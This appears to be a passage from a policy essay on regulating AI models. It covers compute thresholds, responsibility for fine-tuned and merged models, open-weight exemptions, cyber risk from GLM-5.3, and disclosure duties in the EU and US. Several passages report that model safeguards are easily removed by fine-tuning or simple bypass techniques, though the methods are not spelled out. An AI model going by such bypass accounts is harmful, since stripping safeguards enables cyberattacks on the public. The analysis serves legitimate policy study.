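That is one two-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the American frontier laws, and about half of the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Newsom's warning about small, specialised models applies to these programs.

Adapting such a model to a particular person is easier still. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 models altered to imitate real individuals on two popular websites. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and 96% imitated women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not all were meant for making sexual images, but many showed signs of that purpose.

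The EU responded in 2026 with a ban based on use. The Digital Omnibus prohibits "nudifying" tools and the AI-assisted creation of child sexual abuse material, as the European Parliament announced when it approved the law in June. The ban on these tools should work best against businesses, which need customers, advertising and a way to take payments, but it will do less to stop a teenager who runs an open-weight model at home.

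Punishing whoever makes or shares the image would cover the teenager, if the police can identify the culprit. Ng's *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* favours this approach because it applies whatever tool is used, even if someone draws the picture pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint. But a victim's most urgent need is usually to get the image taken down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 therefore also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which the victim can make without knowing who created the image or with which model.

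### When every employer makes the same mistake

Duties on deployers also have a weakness, because each deployer sees only its own decisions. Suppose ten employers use screening tools that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten.

chance of ten wrongful rejections if the tools err independently = 0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million

chance if all ten use the same tool and it errs in the same way = 0.2, or 1 in 5

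Every employer's own audit would give the same 20% in both cases. Only someone who can compare results across employers, such as the vendor or a regulator, would notice that one fifth of qualified people could not get an interview anywhere.

Models bought from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make the same mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The 60%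 figure comes from test questions, so it doesn't establish how many real applicants have been wrongly rejected everywhere they applied.

An earlier study gives some reason to think deployers can reduce the problem. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. When systems shared a base model instead, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how each system had been adapted. How the start-up fine-tunes its hiring tool may therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

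Shared errors are a good argument for duties on suppliers, but not necessarily on frontier developers. Humana, another large insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar class action, according to Potter. A mistake in that program could have affected patients of both companies, and its supplier was the obvious party to test it. A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not have required the supplier to test the program.

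Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for putting a duty on the developer, and it is one of the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow to their argument about context. Part of the remedy is to remove it from training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected items among the billions of image links in LAION-5B, a public dataset whose images developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

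Removing those items is necessary but may not be enough, since a model can combine what it has learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Developers would also have to exclude one of these two kinds of picture from the training data, or test whether the model can combine them. This duty would have to cover small image models too, so it should apply to any model that can produce realistic images of people, regardless of how much computation its training took.

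## Who answers for a model after someone else changes it

A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model that another organisation trained. The term covers the start-up in the hiring example, a stranger who retrains downloaded weights, and someone who spends 15 minutes adapting an image model to imitate a real woman. The original developer may know nothing about the change. A law that puts duties on a model's developer has to settle whether the original developer or the modifier answers for the changed version.

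### How models change

| Change | What the modifier does | What enters a count of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data | The further training |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | Almost nothing for the merging itself, but the EU adds up the training of the combined models |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on another model's outputs | The new model's training, but not the older model's |
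| Added tools | Connects the model to a web browser, or to a program that lets it work as an agent | Nothing |
| More computation in use | Has the model produce many answers and picks the best | Nothing |

Counts of training compute are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. A small company might average two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and sell the result. The averaging takes little work, but under the European Commission's guidelines the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold for systemic risk. Conversely, a model distilled from a frontier model can have much of that model's skill and still have a low count.

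Cheap changes can also make a model much more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a 2023 review of ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On such a benchmark, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore match one trained with:

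5 × 3 × 10^25 = 1.5 × 10^26 operations

That is above the American threshold of 10^26, although the model's own count would hardly have changed. Someone modifying a model in 2026 probably has less to gain, since developers now apply many of these techniques before release. Williams and colleagues also report that modest further training can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

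### The European one-third rule

A recital of the AI Act mentions that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

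The Commission's draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final version uses a proportion because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Fine-tuning a 200-billion-parameter model takes about 200 times as much computation as fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on the same documents.

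A modifier may not know how much computation the original took. If it can't reasonably find out or make an estimate, the Commission uses fixed values instead:

original model with systemic risk: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

any other general-purpose model: 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22

These fixed values can be far stricter than the main rule. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26, while the fixed value is less than 1% of the original total. A developer that keeps its training total secret therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers.

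A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

Under the guidelines, the original provider's changes never create a new model, however large. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it is less clear who the modifier is. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would usually make the developer the modifier.

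The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. One reason it gives for holding those who make larger changes responsible is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is doubtful if a modifier can greatly improve a model for 1% of its training cost. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could set a different threshold.

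### SB 1047's fixed threshold

Under California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), anyone who fine-tuned a model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This would have applied only if the original model was itself above the bill's main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

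California's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was lower than the EU's for every model the bill covered, because the EU's is a third of the computation used for the original model, which is about 3.3 × 10^25 even for an original that took only 10^26. If the original took 10^27 operations, a modifier would have reached the Californian threshold at 3% of that.

Below the threshold, the bill made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", even if someone else had changed them. These included unmodified copies, copies with added tools and copies combined with other software. The developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its safety plan had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications.

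The part on fine-tuning seems to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 did not qualify on that ground, although cheap fine-tuning is by far the most common kind. A court might still have counted it as a derivative because it came with other software.

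### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the 10^26 count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer must also publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

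The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to set detailed criteria.

This definition can cover a new tool that needs no training at all, which a compute threshold would miss. But it is an odd fit for the 10^26 count, because a change in deployment may add nothing to the total. The bill also leaves it unclear whose work counts. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it:

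9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

If the second company's count includes the first company's training, the second company is a frontier developer, even though it did less than a fifth of the training. If each company counts only its own training, neither is a frontier developer, and no one is responsible for a model above the threshold.

Under the first reading, anyone who even briefly fine-tuned a model already above 10^26 could become a frontier developer who must publish reports and disclose serious incidents. The sponsors probably don't want that. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", not start-ups. The planned criteria may not resolve whose changes count, since the bill only calls for the Under Secretary to define which changes are substantial.

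### One model and two modifiers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. One business fine-tunes it with 1% of that amount, and another with 40%. The table shows who would be responsible for each changed version, first for this model and then for one four times as large that cost $200 million to train.

| Original training | Further training | European Commission guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
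|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1% = 3 × 10^23 | Original developer, for changes it could foresee | Nobody | Nobody |
| 3 × 10^25 | 40% = 1.2 × 10^25 | Modifier | Nobody | Nobody |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1% = 1.2 × 10^24 | Original developer, for changes it could foresee | Probably the original developer | Unclear |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 40% = 4.8 × 10^25 | Modifier | Modifier | Unclear |

A third of the smaller model's training compute is 10^25 operations, so only the second business passes the threshold for becoming a provider under EU law. The Commission's draft would have covered the first business too, because its 3 × 10^23 operations are a hundred times the proposed threshold. Neither American bill applies to the smaller model, because it stays below 10^26 operations even after the larger modification.

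For the larger model, SB 1047 would have made the second business a developer. The first business would have spent about $2 million on fine-tuning, so the drafting mistake leaves some doubt about who would have been responsible for its version. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so both businesses are in the same uncertain position.

### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

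CCIA, a trade association which represents technology companies, argues in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that California's SB 53 and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act focus on large developers, although other businesses can change a model in ways that make it less safe. It also objects that SB 53 does not state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model.

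In the version on Counsel Stack, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This helps the developer when someone else's tool causes the harm, but it doesn't clearly cover fine-tuning, so CCIA is right that the law is uncertain here. However, ending the original developer's duties would not make the changed model safer unless the modifier took on duties of its own.

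Imposing duties on everyone who modifies a model would be a huge undertaking. Williams and colleagues note that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, and many modifiers know too little about the original model to test it properly.

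Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which modifying a model had caused concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was to blame. Sexual deepfakes are a plausible exception.

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: duties on modifiers, duties on original developers to guard against later changes, and no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They expect duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level and regulating them would meaningfully reduce it.

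A developer that hosts its model can guard against later changes by checking customers before allowing extensive fine-tuning, watching for training data about weapons, and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training computation, or make additional checks. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this, so it would have to test likely modifications before release and leave a margin of safety. The main drawback of this approach is that developers may also restrict useful modifications.

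Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers who need duties of their own build on the original developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. A modifier that stayed within its limits might need to do little more than confirm that it had. One that went beyond them would have to run its own tests. This is a better dividing line than the amount of computation used because it depends on how the modification affects the model's safety, but it works only if the developer tells modifiers what the limits are.

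A legislature could instead cover anyone with reason to believe a modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. That would include dangerous changes that are cheap to make, but honest businesses would find it harder to know whether the law applied to them.

### Changes that fall between the parties

The EU rule makes those who modify a model responsible for very large fine-tuning runs and, on a literal reading, for some merged models. SB 1047 would also have covered large fine-tuning runs and left the original developer responsible for copies with added tools. The FRONTIER Act covers new tools and features that a frontier developer adds to its own model, but it has no clear rule for changes made by anyone else.

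None of the three has a special rule for distillation. A company that distils a frontier model into one trained with 10^24 operations counts only as the developer of a small model. In the EU it would have the basic duties of a model provider but normally not the safety duties. The European Commission can impose the safety duties by designating the model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The American bills don't give officials this power.

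Sun and colleagues' definition of a model excludes added tools, so these mostly fall under rules on AI systems. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a business can still become a provider under them by connecting a model to recruitment software or by changing a system's purpose.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a company fine-tunes a model for general use with little computation. If the company uses 1% of the original training computation to modify an open-weight model, weakens its safeguards and offers the result as an ordinary chatbot, it has changed the model too little to count as a model provider under the Commission's test. The chatbot may not be a high-risk system either, particularly if the company's terms exclude high-risk uses. The original developer may have assessed the risk of such changes before release, but it cannot fix the company's copy.

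## Exemptions for open-source and open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. The licence may forbid criminal use, but the developer has little chance of finding out who breaks it.

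Duties to monitor a model or shut it down make little sense for copies that the developer can't see. A legislature can excuse developers of open models from such duties, or it can demand more of them before release because they can do little afterward. Demanding more could amount to a ban if no test can show that a capable model is safe to publish.

"Open" can also mean different things. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls a model fully open-source if its developer releases the code, the training data and the weights. Most of the models in this dispute are only open-weight.

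### What the defenders want to protect

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work, and nobody else can change or discontinue its copy. AISI lists all of these as benefits and adds that some safety research is possible only with the weights. Open models are also cheap, for criminals as well as legitimate users. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

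Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

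These are good reasons not to ban open release, but they don't justify an exemption from every duty. A hospital could still run the model if its developer had to document it. The cost of compliance is a better reason for an exemption, and it applies much more to a university group with a small model than to a company the size of Alibaba.

### The European exemption

The AI Act exempts the provider of an open-source general-purpose model without systemic risk from its two documentation duties, but the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Such a provider also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The European Commission explains that an open-source release already makes a model transparent in most respects, but doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or compliance with copyright law.

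To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Publishing the training data is not a condition, so a model can count as open source in the EU without being fully open-source in the American commission's sense. The Commission's guidelines also settle many practical questions:

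| Licence term or business practice | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must pass an identity check that does not discriminate unfairly | Yes |
| The licence forbids uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, in proportionate and non-discriminatory terms | Yes |
| The developer sells optional support or premium versions | Yes |
| The licence allows research only | No |
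| Companies with many users need a separate licence | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own site, which carries paid advertising | No |
| The developer collects users' personal data for purposes other than security | No |

Some popular models may fail this test. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the guidelines, such a term ends the exemption for the whole model, even for small users.

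The exemption also ends if a model poses systemic risk. This fits the reason for the exemption, because published weights can partly replace a document describing the model but not an assessment of what the model could help someone do.

The problem is the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train many models and scores them on an index of overall capability:

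| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and the scores have wide margins of error, but even a large error would leave the two open models far more capable than GPT-4 and below the threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. The Act therefore presumes systemic risk for an obsolete model from 2023 but not for much stronger models that anyone can download. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and it has most reason to use that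 power for open-weight models.

### Openness in American law

SB 1047 exempted downloaded copies of a model from its shutdown requirement but not from its duty of reasonable care, which is partly why Howard and others saw the bill as a threat to open models.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply based on computation and revenue, so a developer can't avoid them by publishing a model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with about a twentieth of the 10^26 operations that trigger these laws. Both models would therefore fall outside the laws even if their weights were closed.

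Under the federal FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer would have to reassess catastrophic risk before releasing a model's weights. This is better targeted than a general exemption because the assessment comes just before an irreversible step. But the requirement would apply only to models above 10^26 operations. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models excluded all open models as of August.

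### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what people can already do. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into company networks. They succeed 80 times with the best model they can already download and would succeed 120 times with a new one, so the marginal risk of releasing the new model is 40 more break-ins.

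marginal risk of the new model = 120 − 80 = 40 more break-ins

Blaming the new model for all 120 break-ins would exaggerate the effect of publishing it. Comparing a model with those already available is fair for a single release but can mislead over several, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five releases that each added 40 break-ins would raise the total from 80 to 280, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date.

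The result also depends on whether closed models belong in the baseline. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) introduced GLM-5.3 and soon published its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has a similar ability. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

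Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. If closed models typically resist these techniques, most criminals could not have used one this way, so GLM-5.3 should be compared with older open models, and its marginal risk would be considerable. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have also found the model highly capable. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

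Evidence of actual harm is thinner. Blanco cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

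The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that around the end of September an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on another open model, made by DeepSeek. Judging the model's marginal risk would require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded without it, which is not known.

### A lead of a few months

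Open models trail closed ones by less than a year on every recent measure. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in overall capability has averaged four months since January 2026. On hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The AISI and Barry figures come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has started to widen again.

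A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected bank.

These gaps limit what duties on closed frontier developers can achieve. Restricting a dangerous model gives defenders about half a year to patch their software before a similar model is free to download. Judging by the 10,000 vulnerabilities, that delay is valuable, but only if defenders use it.

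### Safeguards that survive release

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing so publicly, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

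Refusal training is weak protection. AISI says people with the weights can often reverse it easily, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. AISI met almost no resistance in its own tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers asked again.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use such information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is likely to help less with hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A law could reasonably require developers to filter out material on biological threats before an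 open release, but for hacking they may have to choose between delaying the release and keeping the weights private.

### Models published abroad

A domestic law on developers works worst when a capable model comes from a company in another country. The AI Act formally applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as doing so. The developer remains the provider even if another company runs the site. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a recall, but a recall would not remove the copies already on people's computers. A foreign developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption also doesn't need a representative in Europe for the Commission to contact.

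The guidelines also cover models whose developers clearly exclude use in the EU. If the start-up in the hiring example were based in London, built its tool on such a model and sold the tool in France, it would become the provider of both. The open-source exemption probably wouldn't help, because the guidelines don't treat a licence that bars use in Europe as free and open-source. The start-up would have to document the training of a model it did not train. European regulators could then hold someone accountable, but they would get little new information.

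In the United States, concern has centred on American companies that use Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They had begun the inquiry in April (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. A regulator therefore could not find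 these uses by tracing payments to the developers, and a duty that depends on a supplier's contract with its customer would not apply.

The chairs compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that models are harder to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The comparison is weaker on dependence on the supplier, because a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy running in the United States. It can stop publishing new versions or change the licence for them, but its users would still have a working model, which would gradually become outdated.

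The report makes 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A June 2025 bill similarly aimed to stop federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*).

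This rule restricts how models are used, although whether it applies depends partly on a model's origin. Washington can't easily make Alibaba test Qwen, but it can tell an American contractor or power company which models not to run. Airbnb could keep its assistant, where an error does limited harm. To comply, a contractor would need to know whether a product contains a renamed Chinese model, so the chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components.

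The ban would protect sensitive systems from flaws in the models they run, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3 and attacking those systems from outside. Defences outside the model matter more against such attacks, including the patching that closed developers' head start makes possible. The chairs also want an American programme to build open-weight models, so that companies have an alternative to the Chinese ones. A sufficiently capable American model could be misused in the same ways as GLM-5.3, but American law could require its developer to filter the training data and test the model before publishing the weights.

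## What developers must tell the businesses that build on their models

In the hiring example, only the developer has certain facts about the base model. Without them, the start-up can't fully assess its tool, and the employer can't be sure of using it properly. The AI Act requires developers to share some of these facts.

### What each business can find out

The start-up can test its finished tool without help, for example by swapping the name on a CV to see whether the ranking changes. It can also examine its own fine-tuning data. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) notes that an organisation can evaluate this data more easily than a base model's training data, which developers usually don't disclose.

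For other questions, the start-up needs the developer:

- Did the training data include the CVs that the start-up uses for testing? If the start-up tests on a public collection that the model has already seen, the tool may do better than it would on new applicants.
- What did the developer do about bias in the training data?
- How well does the training data cover languages in which the start-up has few applications to test?
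- What faults have other customers already found?

The employer needs to know how often the tool is wrong, for which applicants, and how much weight a recruiter should give to its ranking. It can compare the rankings with its own hiring records, but a company that hires a dozen people a year won't have enough data to detect a moderate bias and has to rely on the start-up's tests.

### From developer to start-up

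Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model's developer to give businesses that plan to build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* sets out the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't mention test results, accuracy or bias. A business could argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, but it would be relying on the general wording of Article 53(1)(b).

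The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who receives each piece of information. Businesses that build on the model get theirs without asking, while authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office and show that they need it.

| Item in the form | Goes to businesses that build on the model? | Available to national authorities on request? |
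|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Broad sources of training data, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects that the data covers | No | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the training data | No | Yes |
| Main stages of training and what they aimed for | No | Yes |
| Computation used in training | No | Yes, to the nearest power of ten |

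An authority investigating the start-up's tool could therefore learn about measures against bias that the developer had never shown the start-up. It might not learn much, since the recommended length for that item is 200 words. Withholding the computation figure also makes it harder for a business to apply the European Commission's one-third test to its fine-tuning when it has to.

If the start-up asks for more information, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to supply what the business needs to understand the model or comply with the AI Act, subject to protection for trade secrets. They normally have 14 days to do so.

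Not every developer has made this promise. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the full code in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Article 53 can still apply to developers that haven't signed, and those it covers have to show in some other way that they comply.

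### The written agreement

Article 25(4) adds a second duty for high-risk systems. The start-up and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the start-up will get so that it can comply fully with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. For recruitment tools, this duty starts with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

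A qualifying open-source model without systemic risk is exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b). But the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) still requires the developer of such a model to have a written agreement with every business that builds it into a high-risk system, even though the developer may not know who has downloaded the weights.

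*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes that the duty arise only when a supplier has a direct contract with the start-up concerning the high-risk system. This is practical, but a start-up that simply downloaded a model would probably get nothing from the developer under Article 25(4). Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input.

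Direct contracts also cause problems when there are several layers of suppliers. For example, 20 hiring tools might be built on one office assistant, whose maker buys models and data from five other companies.

separate agreements with every supplier = 20 × (1 + 5) = 120

agreements along the chain = 20 + 5 = 25

Schnurr prefers the chain, in which each company gets information from its own suppliers and passes on what its customers need. This requires fewer contracts and works when the start-up doesn't know who supplied the assistant's maker. But the maker may not realise which facts matter for hiring. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives little detail about duties further up the chain, and asks for official guidance.

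Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Like the similar exclusion in Article 25(2), this gives developers an easy way to avoid sharing information. He worries that developers who find the duties too vague or demanding may refuse to supply high-risk businesses at all. Either way, a start-up could end up without a supplier willing to help.

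### From start-up to employer

The start-up has to inform the employer in turn. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must include its purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also include how well it performs for particular groups "when appropriate". That seems appropriate for almost any hiring tool, but the start-up makes the first decision. According to Schnurr, the technical documentation kept for regulators should include accuracy for specific groups, so the start-up will often have the figures anyway.

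*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces this information from the model's developer to the software provider, then to the personnel department and the applicant. It warns that depending on the developer can leave gaps.

American frontier laws don't set up such a chain. They require developers to assess catastrophic risks and to report to the public or the government. A start-up can read the public reports, but those reports don't have to cover problems such as age bias in hiring. Colorado's original 2024 AI law was closer to the European approach because it required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about the systems' limitations and risk of discrimination.

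### What developers disclose in practice

The most systematic evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure about their main models. Of these indicators, 34 cover the data, computation and labour behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and its effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

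The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation, and how customers use their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This is the same problem the start-up had with public CVs, and it makes developers' own test results harder to trust.
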